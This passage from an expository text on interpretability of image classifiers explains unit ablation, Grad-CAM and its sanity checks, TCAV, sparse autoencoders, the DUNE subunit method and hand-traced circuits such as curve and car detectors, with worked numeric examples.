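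The categories' lists of top 20 units overlap. The 365 lists have 7,300 places in total but only 512 units to fill them, so an average unit is among the top 20 for about 14 categories. Bau and colleagues found that units important to many categories matched named concepts best. This makes sense for a concept like snow, which helps to recognize many kinds of places.

The experiment ranked the units using training photographs, and the table uses different photographs, so the result is not just a product of choosing the units that happened to do worst in the test. But these are the last convolutional units of VGG-16, which has no shortcuts, so the experiment doesn't show that 20 units in the middle of ResNet-50 would be as important to one category.

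### Training networks with fewer selective units

Removing a unit shows whether a finished network depends on it. It can't show whether the network needed such a unit in the first place, because the other weights were set during training with that unit present. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. They used the loss

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\, \mu_{SI},$$

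where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the units. Training lowers the loss, so a negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it.

In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, setting $\alpha = -1$, which discourages selectivity, reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Accuracy still matched the ordinary network's when selectivity was reduced to 0.12. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, and accuracy fell to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity to about a twentieth of its usual value lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

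A network trained to make its single units less selective might move that selectivity to directions that combine several units. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most selective combinations. These became less selective too, so the training had not merely moved the selectivity from single units to combinations.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) found different results for a full-size ResNet-50. When the network was trained on ImageNet, selectivity rose sharply in the first round of training, then fell within a few rounds in every stage except the last. Discouraging selectivity in the early and intermediate stages from the start made the network significantly worse, but doing so only from round five onwards made little difference.

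This partly contradicts the improvement in ResNet-18. The researchers used different networks and photographs and discouraged selectivity in different layers, so it is unclear which difference matters. Ranadive and colleagues suspect that selective units provide crude shortcuts to the right answer early in training, and that the selective units in the earlier stages of the finished network are mostly left over from then.

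They also removed progressively larger groups of units from ResNet-50. In the first three stages, removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units at random. In the last stage, conv5_x, it did more damage, as expected so close to the category scores. Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship between selectivity and damage in late layers, but they removed units one at a time.

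### What redundancy hides

Most of these findings answer different questions. Morcos and colleagues measured average damage, and Zhou and colleagues looked for the category damaged most. Leavitt and Morcos asked whether a differently trained network could work without selective units. A network with a bed unit can depend on it to recognize bedrooms even if another network, trained not to form such units, recognizes bedrooms just as well.

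But a small effect from removing one unit can also mean that another unit does the same job. Two ReLUs are enough to produce this:

$$y = \max(0,\; u + v) - \max(0,\; u + v - 1).$$

If $u$ and $v$ are both 1, $y$ is 2 − 1 = 1. Removing either unit leaves $y$ at 1 − 0 = 1, but removing both makes it 0. Testing each unit separately would suggest that neither matters, even though $y$ depends only on these two.

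Testing units in pairs would catch this case but would take far more work. The 2,048 output units of conv5_x form about 2.1 million pairs, and three units could also share a function. Zhou and colleagues tested fewer combinations. For each category, they repeatedly removed the unit whose removal lowered accuracy the most at that step. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, accuracy on the category fell by about 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random units had a negligible effect.

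This search can still miss the pair in the formula, because neither unit looks worth removing first. A large effect from removing a unit is good evidence that the unit matters. But ResNets tolerate losing whole blocks, which suggests that they have plenty of redundancy, so a small effect is only weak evidence that a unit doesn't matter.

### Heat maps

Someone who wants to know why the network called one particular photograph a goldfish may not need to know what every unit does. A heat map colours the parts of the photograph that counted towards the answer. A widely used method is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*. It weights each unit in a chosen layer by the average gradient of the category's score:

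$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $Z$ is the number of positions and $L^c$ is the map. In the last layer of ResNet-50, $a_k$ is the average of 49 activations, so the gradient for unit $k$ is $w_{ck}/49$ at every position, and $\alpha_k^c$ has the same value. Apart from this constant factor, the Grad-CAM map is the exact sum from the final layer, split up by position, with negative totals replaced by zero.

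That last step can remove a lot. Take two units with weights of 1 and −1 and these activation maps:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^1 - A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The total is zero, so the two units together add nothing to the score. The heat map still has a bright spot at the top left because the ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included this step because negative regions probably belong to other categories, and because maps without it sometimes highlighted more than the target category. Explaining why the score wasn't higher requires the negative values as well.

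The sum is exact for positions in the 7 × 7 grid but not for pixels. Software enlarges each position to a square of 32 × 32 pixels, although the activations at that position can depend on pixels anywhere in the photograph. In earlier layers, the sum isn't exact even for positions, because the gradients vary with the position and the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from shallower layers of ResNets were much worse at distinguishing categories.

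A heat map also shows only which part of the image affected the classifier's answer, so a bright patch over the goldfish could come from its colour, its fins or its outline.

### Testing heat maps with random weights

A heat map that covers the goldfish looks convincing, but an edge detector would also highlight the goldfish without using the classifier at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests:

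1. Replace the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and see whether the map changes.
2. Train a second network on shuffled labels and compare its maps with those of the normal network.

A map that stays the same can't explain what the network learned. Plain gradients, which measure how much the score would change with each pixel, passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels, failed because its maps stayed nearly the same even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

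Other methods, such as multiplying each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, gave mixed results. When the network had random weights, the signs in the resulting maps no longer matched the original ones, but the outline of a bird was still visible. A person looking only at the brightness could easily have mistaken the map for a real explanation.

The test results depend on the photographs and on how the maps are compared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version, so its maps can depend on what the network learned. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out one common measure of similarity because earlier work found that its scores can stay misleadingly high when the structure of the input survives the randomization.

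A map can also pass the test without explaining anything about the network. For example, a program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and colour the photograph with the results. Any change to the weights would then produce a completely different map.

### Covering the highlighted regions

A more direct test is to cover the highlighted regions and see whether the network's confidence falls. The experimenter then has to choose what to put in place of the pixels, which is the same problem as choosing a value for a switched-off unit.

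In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) showed how much the way patches are removed matters for a vision transformer that classifies breast scans. They removed patches in order of importance and averaged the network's confidence over the removals, so a lower score means a better importance map. When they blacked the patches out, six methods for ranking importance scored between 0.346 and 0.358, about the same as a random order at 0.355. When they left the patches out of the transformer's computation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and a random order 0.512. A convolution has no equally simple way to leave a patch out, so this improvement doesn't carry over directly to ResNets.

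Grad-CAM did much worse in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026), which tested seventeen kinds of map on a detector of AI-generated product photographs. Twelve beat a random map on edited photographs and eight on fully generated ones, but no variant of Grad-CAM did. On an earlier version of the detector, which classified nearly all edited photographs as real, none of the maps tested beat a random one.

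The two results may differ because a tumour is in one place, while signs of AI generation can be spread over the whole picture, leaving no small region for a heat map to highlight. Both classifiers use transformers, where Grad-CAM lacks the exact connection to the score that it has in ResNet-50's last layer. Neither result directly measures how well Grad-CAM works in transformers.

Even a heatmap that highlights the right region can be hard to interpret. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a model that learned to rely on a marker added to photographs of one class. Its accuracy was 98% with the marker and 63% without it. On photographs without the marker, Grad-CAM's brightest point was still where the marker would have been in 92% of cases, compared with 56% for plain gradients. Someone who already suspected that the model depended on the marker could recognize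 this in the heatmap, but anyone else would see a bright spot over irrelevant background.

For ResNet-50's last layer, a person could split the heat map into its 2,048 terms. For a photograph of a goldfish, they could then list the ten units that most favour "goldfish" over "tench" and show where each is active. The list would be exact, but it would explain the classifier's answer only as well as someone could describe those ten units.

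## Describing a layer by directions or subunits instead of units

Unit 136 in ResNet-50's last stage responds to skiing and, less strongly, to dogs, so any short name for it leaves something out. Researchers can instead describe the layer's activations with directions, each of which combines many units, or with subunits, which are pieces of a single unit.

### Directions for concepts that a person chooses

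Someone who already knows which concept they are looking for can fit a direction to examples of it. The best-known method is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2017. To test whether stripes affect the score for "zebra", it works as follows:

1. A person collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs.
2. A program runs both sets through the network and records the activations $h$ of one layer.
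3. It fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The classifier's weights $v$ are the direction for "striped".
4. For each photograph of a zebra, it calculates how the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

$$S = \frac{\partial s_{\text{zebra}}}{\partial h} \cdot v.$$

5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S$ is positive.

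Suppose a layer has two units and $v = (0.8, -0.6)$. For a photograph with the gradient (2, 1), $S$ is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, so a small move toward "striped" raises the "zebra" score. For one with the gradient (0.5, 1), $S$ is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the same move lowers it. Only the sign of $S$ counts, so a concept that raises the "zebra" score by a tiny amount in every photograph gets a perfect result.

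A meaningless direction is easy to find. A linear classifier can nearly always separate two sets of photographs if the layer has more activations than there are photographs. The end of conv4_x has 14 × 14 × 1,024 = 200,704 activations, so if 200 photographs were split into two sets at random, some direction would almost certainly separate them perfectly. A direction is useful only if it also separates photographs that were not used to fit it.

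Even then, the classifier shows only that the information is present in the layer. Shi and colleagues rank such a result near the bottom of their scale of claims about a feature, because claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour. The method also can't find a concept that nobody has collected photographs of.

### Factorizing the activations

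Matrix factorization looks for directions without being given any concepts. Write the activations as a table $A$ with one row per image patch and one column per unit. Then look for two smaller tables without negative numbers whose product is close to $A$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

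Each row of the last table is a direction, and the table before it gives the amount of each direction in each patch. The first patch contains only the first direction, the second contains only the second, and the third contains both. The middle unit is active in all three patches and would look polysemantic if examined on its own. The ban on negative numbers suits activations that have been through a ReLU, and it prevents directions from cancelling each other.

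CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds directions by factorizing the activations of crops from photographs of one category. If a direction still seems to mix several things, CRAFT can factorize the activations of an earlier layer to separate them.

The person using the method has to choose the number of directions, and the factorization only approximates real activations. The example also has fewer directions than units, but if a layer stores more features than it has units, as the theory of superposition proposes, describing it requires more directions than units.

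### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder allows for this. It takes the list $x$ of a layer's $N$ activations at one position and turns it into a longer list $z$ of $D$ numbers, most of them zero. From these it then tries to reconstruct $x$. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use a standard form:

$$z = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b), \qquad x' = \sum_{i=1}^{D} z_i\, d_i.$$

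The first formula is the encoder and the second the decoder. The vectors $d_i$ are the dictionary, and each of them is a direction in the layer. In a convolutional layer every position is a separate example, so one photograph supplies 196 examples at the end of conv4_x. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{D} |z_i|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most of the $z_i$ at zero. The two terms pull against each other even in the simplest case. Suppose the activations consist of a single feature with strength $a$, and its direction has length 1 and is in the dictionary. The best $z$ minimizes $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which gives

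$$z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 1 is reconstructed as 0.9, and one of strength 0.1 as 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the first is reconstructed as 0.5. A higher penalty leaves fewer active directions to interpret but makes the reconstruction worse. Some newer autoencoders avoid shrinking the features by dropping the penalty, keeping the $k$ largest entries of $z$, and setting the rest to zero.

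The penalty can also favour the wrong explanation. In the earlier example of five features in two units, a snout and a leaf together gave the same activations as a wheel with a strength of 0.62. Both explanations reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the penalty is $2\lambda$ for the snout and leaf and $0.62\lambda$ for the wheel. The training loss is therefore lower for the wheel, even though the image contains a snout and a leaf and no wheel.

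Another problem is that two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of autoencoder three times each on one layer of DINOv2, changing only the random starting values. They paired the directions from different runs and averaged the cosines of the pairs, so identical dictionaries would score 1. The plain kind scored 0.13, which by a rough calculation is what the best matches between two sets of random directions of this size would score. "Matching pursuit" autoencoders, which select directions one after another, scored 0.78, and "archetypal" ones, designed for stability, scored 0.87.

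So if one run finds a "dog's snout" direction, another may not, and it is unclear which dictionary reflects the network's own directions. Common evaluations may not settle this. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several such evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

### What autoencoders found in convolutional classifiers

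The best argument for using autoencoders on an image classifier comes from GoogLeNet. Its early layers have units that detect curves at various orientations, but some orientations were missing. In 2024 Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on these layers and reported additional curve detectors for the missing orientations. This is more convincing than finding a direction whose top photographs look coherent, because the known units already gave reason to expect these detectors. Autoencoders also improved the automated score of the ResNet-50 layer mentioned earlier.

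Researchers have also used autoencoders to estimate how much superposition a network has. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) examines whether superposition explains why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. Each overlapping feature adds a little to the read-out of the others, so an attacker could nudge many unrelated features at once, and the small errors would add up. If attacks work this way, training a network to resist them should reduce superposition.

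Training toy networks with 100 features and 20 units to resist attacks reduced their superposition, which can be measured exactly in networks like these. For real networks, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different strengths. On each one they trained autoencoders that kept only the 8, 16 or 32 largest entries. Reconstruction error was lower for more robust networks, and they take this as a sign of less superposition.

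The paper mistakenly gives the widths of the networks' four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which are the widths of ResNet-50. ResNet-18 has 64, 128, 256 and 512. This shouldn't affect the trend, provided all the networks had the same design, but it does affect estimates of how crowded a layer is. On ordinary photographs, about 126 directions were active in the last stage. If they were random and equally strong, the typical noise in a read-out would be 0.25 with 2,048 units and 0.50 with 512.

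Gorton and Lewis write that they have no hypothesis for how the autoencoder's error could fall without a fall in superposition. One hypothesis is that robust training reduces the number of features active at a time. A layer with 64 units and 64 features, one per unit, has no superposition. If 16 features are active at a time, an autoencoder that keeps 8 entries must lose half of them. If robust training reduces the number of active features to 8, the error can drop to zero with no change in superposition.

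They also found that attacked images activated more directions than ordinary ones, 351 instead of 126 in the last stage for the stronger of two attacks. This fits their explanation, but an autoencoder may use more directions to represent any unusual activations, whatever their cause.

Bereska and colleagues tested the same prediction with a different measure. They calculate each direction's share $p_i$ of the total activation in $z$, and from these an effective number of features:

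$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}.$$

Three directions with equal shares count as 3. With shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, they count as 1.5 because two of them contribute little. A layer with $N$ units has superposition if this count, $F$, is larger than $N$. In 100 toy networks, the counts had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, robust training reduced the effective number of features by up to half in the early layers but increased it up to fourfold in the deep layers. In a version with a quarter of the channels, the increase in the deep layers disappeared. Bereska and colleagues conclude that robust training adds features when a network has spare capacity and removes them when it doesn't.

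The two papers may both be right, since a ResNet-18 has much more room for CIFAR-10's ten categories than for ImageNet's 1,000. They also use different measures, and neither is a count of the network's real features. Bereska and colleagues found that $F$ keeps growing as the dictionary grows if the penalty is too weak, and they advise using it only to compare networks under identical settings. It is too early to say how much superposition a ResNet has, or even whether robust training raises or lowers it.

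### Splitting a unit by its inputs

An autoencoder uses only a layer's activations. Another approach is to examine how the previous layer produced them. If cats and cars both activate a unit, they probably do so through different units in the previous layer, so the unit's inputs should show whether a cat or a car activated it.

PURE, a method from 2024, takes the images that most activate a unit and groups them by which earlier units contributed to the activation. It treats each group as a "virtual" unit. The network itself doesn't change, so nobody can switch off one virtual unit to see what happens. The user also has to choose the number of groups in advance.

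Hesse and colleagues (2025) went further and split the weights of convolutional channels, so that the parts really exist and together compute what the original channel did. According to Bağcı and colleagues, this method needs category labels and leaves a remainder that nobody can interpret.

DUNE ("disentangling units with no error") also divides the weights, but it works without labels. The following made-up unit has three inputs, a bias of −1 and two unrelated causes:

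| | Whiskers | Wheels | Smooth curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Input activations for a cat | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Input activations for a car | 0 | 2 | 1 |

For the cat the unit's value is 6 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 6, and for the car it is 0 + 6 + 1 − 1 = 6. The unit's value alone can't tell the two apart. DUNE splits the unit in four steps:

1. **Collect the top activations.** The program finds the positions in a large set of photographs where the unit is most active. For DINOv2 it kept the top 400,000 of roughly 2.6 million, far more than the nine or so pictures that people usually look at.
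2. **Compute and cluster the contributions.** At each of these positions, every input's contribution is its weight times its activation, here (6, 0, 1) for the cat and (0, 6, 1) for the car. The program scales each list to length 1, giving (0.99, 0, 0.16) and (0, 0.99, 0.16), so that only the pattern matters. A clustering program groups similar lists and averages each group.
3. **Divide the weights.** If an input contributes clearly more to one group than to the others, that group's subunit gets the whole weight. Several groups can also win an input together and share its weight. If there is no clear winner, all subunits get an equal part. The cat subunit therefore gets the weights (2, 0, 0.5) and the car subunit (0, 3, 0.5). The bias is divided too, and each subunit gets −0.5.
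4. **Add the subunits up.** Their sum replaces the original unit.

For the cat, the cat subunit has the value 6 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 6 and the car subunit has the value 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. For the car, the two values are swapped. The subunits sum to 6 in both cases, as before.

A group contributes clearly more to an input than the others if its average contribution, multiplied by a margin $\rho$ between 0 and 1, is still larger than that of every other group. The program tries twenty values of $\rho$ for each unit and keeps the one for which the subunits respond most to their own group and least to the others.

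Before the ReLU, the subunits' values add up exactly to the original unit's value for every possible image, because the divided weights add up to the original ones. For example, a patch with a whisker activation of 1 and no other activations gives the subunits values of 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1. Applying the ReLU to each subunit first would turn the −0.5 into 0, making the sum 1.5.

The second step is the most open to doubt, because it assumes that different concepts arrive through different inputs. If a unit in the previous layer responds to both cats and cars, and most of the activation comes through it, the two lists of contributions look alike and DUNE can't separate the two concepts.

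Splitting a unit into subunits also describes how its activation arose, which is not quite the same as describing the information it passes to later layers. In the example, the unit passes a 6 to the next layer whether there was a cat or a car. The two cases can be told apart from the subunits only because subunits are based on the unit's inputs, and whether the rest of the network can distinguish them depends on its other units.

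### Clarity against exactness

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with ten other methods on the 768-unit last layer of a DINOv2 model. Most of the methods produced eight times as many items as there are units. PCA, an older method, finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. It can't produce more directions than there are units, and it did best with a quarter as many directions as units.

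Their coherence score measures how similar the 100 images are that most activate an item:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} w_i w_j\, (e_i \cdot e_j)}{\sum_{i \neq j} w_i w_j}.$$

Here $e_i$ is DINOv2's own list of activations at the point in image $i$ where the item peaks, scaled to length 1, and $w_i$ is larger for images that activate the item more. The second measure is the correlation score that Oikarinen and Weng used for ResNet-50's units, but with only one concept per item. "Variation reproduced" is 100% if the method recovers every activation exactly. Accuracy is measured on ImageNet, with the reconstructed activations in place of the real ones.

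| Description of the layer | Coherence (out of 100) | Correlation with one concept | Variation reproduced | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 0.10 | 100% | 84.3% |
| PCA | 33.0 | 0.14 | 84.2% | 81.8% |
| Semi-NMF (factorization) | 51.2 | 0.26 | 57.2% | 78.3% |
| Plain autoencoder | 19.3 | 0.11 | 47.8% | 77.6% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 0.08 | 99.97% | 84.3% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 0.33 | 84.8% | 81.3% |
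| Matching pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 0.32 | 90.3% | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 0.34 | 100% | 84.3% |

Except for DUNE, every method that scored better than the original units on both measures of clarity lost some accuracy. The JumpReLU autoencoder lost almost no accuracy, but its directions were less clear than the original units. The researchers chose each autoencoder's settings for low error and few active directions, so other settings might have made the directions clearer.

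Dividing the weights at random preserves the network's outputs just as well as DUNE does, so DUNE's exactness is not evidence that its subunits are the right ones. When Bağcı and colleagues tried random division, the subunits had a coherence of 35.7, about the same as whole units. DUNE's gain in coherence therefore comes from the clustering and not merely from having more pieces.

The coherence score is less trustworthy because it measures similarity in the same activations that the methods decompose, which favors methods that simply look for clusters there. One such variant scored 80.1, well above DUNE, but its correlation with a single concept was only 0.26. Three vision-language models that compared grids of top images side by side produced a different ranking, preferring Semi-NMF's grids in 78% of comparisons and DUNE's in 67%. No people took part in these comparisons. Bağcı and colleagues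 acknowledge that such scores may not capture whether an item stands for one concept that a person would recognize.

The subunits are still not well explained in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.34 means the best single concept accounts for about 12% of the variation in a subunit's activation.

Changing units, subunits or directions and observing the effect is a test that doesn't depend on how pictures look. Bağcı and colleagues did this in LLaVA-OneVision, a system that writes captions for photographs, by suppressing those that supported a chosen object, such as a cake. With settings that removed the object from slightly over half of the captions, the captions kept 67% of the other objects with DUNE's subunits, 60% with the best autoencoder and 41% with the original units. The subunits therefore separate effects that whole units mix, although suppressing them still removed a third of the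 other objects.

DUNE was also the most stable method that isn't fully deterministic, with a similarity of 0.92 between runs. This comparison favors DUNE because it has no random starting values and its three runs had identical inputs, while the autoencoders had different random starting values each time.

### From DINOv2 to a ResNet

DINOv2 is a vision transformer. The comparison across model families also includes a convolutional network, ConvNeXt V2-Base, where DUNE does less well:

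| Description of the layer | Coherence (out of 100) | Correlation with one concept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 9.9 | 0.18 | 86.74% |
| Matching pursuit autoencoder | 30.4 | 0.33 | 86.69% |
| DUNE | 32.7 | 0.19 | 86.74% |

A single concept predicts the subunits hardly better than it predicts the original units, and the vision-language models ranked DUNE fourth of six. The autoencoder's error lowers accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, or about 25 of the 50,000 validation photographs. In a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs, no autoencoder lowered accuracy by more than about 0.2 points. Avoiding this error with an exact method matters more in DINOv2 than in these two networks.

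Besides reducing accuracy, the autoencoder for ConvNeXt V2 reproduced only 84% of the variation in the activations. The remaining 16% barely affects which category gets the highest score, but it may matter to someone who wants to know how the network computes its scores.

Bağcı and colleagues restrict DUNE to linear layers and 1 × 1 convolutions. This is a mild restriction in ResNet-50, where 1 × 1 convolutions produce 18,880 of the 22,720 units. The same arithmetic should also work for a 3 × 3 convolution, which is a weighted sum with nine times as many inputs.

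The shortcuts are a bigger obstacle. Most of those 18,880 units are outputs of a block's last convolution, which the network adds to the running sum carried by the shortcut. If a channel enters a block at 3 and the block adds −1, DUNE can split the −1 but not the 3. We could treat the shortcut as one more input with a weight of 1, but that input is a mixture of everything the earlier blocks added.

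### More items to understand

The clearer descriptions are all longer. Splitting each of ResNet-50's 22,720 units into eight subunits would produce about 182,000 subunits. At twenty words each, reading their descriptions would take about 240 hours, compared with 30 hours for the units.

It also isn't clear that eight is the right number, because DUNE doesn't measure how many features a unit mixes. The clustering program sets the number of groups for each unit, but that number depends on settings such as the minimum group size, normally 1,000 positions. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted such settings until the total number of subunits matched the autoencoders they were comparing with, and got four, eight or sixteen times as many subunits as units from the same layer.

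Many of the subunits are probably duplicates. DUNE treats every unit separately, so if dogs activate fifty units, it can produce fifty dog subunits with nothing linking them. An autoencoder would ideally have one dog direction. The subunits are also rarely exactly zero, so fully describing one photograph requires nearly all of them, while most autoencoders in the comparison were trained with a target of about 20 active directions per position.

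Bağcı and colleagues mention that removing duplicates would make DUNE inexact, but interpreting the network doesn't require removing them. Someone could keep all fifty dog subunits, write one description for the group, and then check on new photographs whether the fifty are active together.

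## Tracing how units are connected

A weight between two units can be interpreted only if we know what both units respond to. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, therefore splits the reverse-engineering of a network into two steps, first understanding all the units correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them. A circuit is a set of units and connections that together compute something identifiable. The best-known examples come from InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), which, unlike ResNet, has no shortcut connections.

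### A car detector

*Zoom In* (Olah et al.) describes a unit in the middle of InceptionV1 that detects cars. Its inputs include units for car windows, car bodies and wheels. The convolution has a 5 × 5 grid of weights for each input, so the weights also show where each part has to be. Windows at the top of the grid raise the car unit's activation, and windows at the bottom lower it. Wheels do the opposite, and car bodies raise it mostly when they are at the bottom.

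A made-up version with only two positions shows how to read such weights. Suppose the window and wheel units each have an activation of 3 where their part appears, and the body unit has an activation of 2 at both.

| Input | Weight at the top | Weight at the bottom | Contribution, upright car | Contribution, upside-down car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 2 | −1 | 6 | −3 |
| Wheels | −1 | 2 | 6 | −3 |
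| Body | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | | | 15 | −3 |

After the ReLU, the output is 15 for the upright car and 0 for the upside-down car. A reader can predict this from the six weights only by using the names in the first column.

*Visualizing Weights* shows the real unit in another way. For each position in the grid, a program synthesizes an image that fits all the weights at that position together. The images show windows above wheels.

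The weights agree well with the pictures, but the explanation is far from complete. The car unit has 5 × 5 × 512 = 12,800 weights connecting it to the 512 units in the previous layer, and only 75 of these come from the window, body and wheel units.

### Ten curve detectors

Researchers tested a family of ten curve detectors in an earlier layer, mixed3b, much more thoroughly. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence:

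| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Synthesized images | They show curves |
| Photographs | The strongest activations come from curves in the expected orientation, moderate ones from less perfect curves |
| Drawn curves | The units respond near the expected orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners |
| Rotated photographs | As one unit's activation falls, that of the unit for the next orientation rises |
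| Incoming weights | They fit a method for detecting curves |
| Outgoing weights | They lead to units for circles, spirals and other curved shapes |
| Weights set by hand | An artificial version behaves much like the original |

The first four tests concern what activates the units. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) ran most of them in *Curve Detectors*, focusing on unit 379. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, curves in a clearly different orientation, and images without a curve. He did this without seeing how strongly each image activated the unit.

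Nearly all the images with high activations showed curves, but high activations are very rare. The researchers therefore calculated how much each group of images contributes to the unit's average activation. An activation of 100 in 1% of cases contributes as much as an activation of 2 in half of them. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the average.

The other 45% of the activation came from images that Cammarata had not labelled as suitable curves. He and his colleagues attribute this to labelling errors and noise, and when they looked at which inputs had activated the unit, they found faint curves in many of the images. Their explanation is plausible, but they already expected to find curves. The simple description clearly accounted for only about half of the activation, even though this is one of the most closely studied units in any image classifier.

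The weights give independent evidence. The inputs come mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer. When an earlier curve detector has the same orientation as the later one, the positive weights in the 5 × 5 grid connecting them lie along a curve. A short piece of curve in the right direction therefore increases the later detector's sum at every point along that arc. Detectors of pieces that bend the opposite way have negative weights at the same points. The whole pattern rotates with the orientation of each detector in the family, so one explanation covers all ten units.

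*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tests this explanation by building a new network and setting its weights by hand. The circuit has roughly 50,000 parameters. The hand-set units responded to drawn curves approximately as the learned units do, across a range of radii and orientations.

Building artificial units is a stronger test than finding an explanation that fits the weights, because a copy based on a wrong explanation would probably not have reproduced the original responses. But the artificial units work less well than the originals across different colours and textures. The researchers understood how the network detects the shape of a curve, but their copy left out some of what makes the original work on photographs.

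Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. If ten units took three months, ResNet-50's 22,720 units would take 568 years. But the researchers say they understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and that this is usually possible for other families. They also sorted all 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers into families, though they gave many units only a few minutes of attention. A quick look may be enough to name a unit, but the earlier experiments on automatic names are a reason to test whether a name predicts the unit's activations on new photographs before trusting it.

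### Dogs facing left and right

Units deeper in the network can have readable connections too. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dogs' heads across four layers. One group of units responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right, and each group inhibits the other. A later unit adds their outputs and responds to a head facing either way. The boundary detector described earlier has the same arrangement, with two sides of an edge instead of two orientations of a head. Olah and colleagues left the obvious test of this circuit, editing its weights, for later work.

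The layer after the car detector has no equally pure car unit. Instead, the car unit feeds several units that mainly respond to dogs, so a feature that had its own unit now shares units with other features. Olah and colleagues regard this as evidence for superposition.

Such mixtures make weights unreadable again. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. The weight is the same for all 25, even though some may matter and others may never occur. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic units as a roadblock for the original circuits project. Using sparse autoencoder directions instead of units is one way to avoid this problem, if the directions are the right ones.

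### What a ResNet makes harder

Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNetV2-50, a variant of ResNet-50. They call this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that tracing in a ResNet can start from some of the same units as in other classifiers. The connections between units are more complicated in ResNets.

Each of ResNet-50's 16 blocks can affect every later block through the running sum. A complete account of the connections would therefore have to cover all 120 pairs of blocks, not just the 15 neighbouring pairs.

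Tracing the wrong part of the sum can be misleading. In the last block of CLIP's ResNet-50, the convolutions make channel 295 respond to monarch butterflies, but the channel's final value responds to daisies because about 98% of it comes through the shortcut. Someone who traced only the convolutions would correctly explain the response to butterflies, which has almost no effect on the final value.

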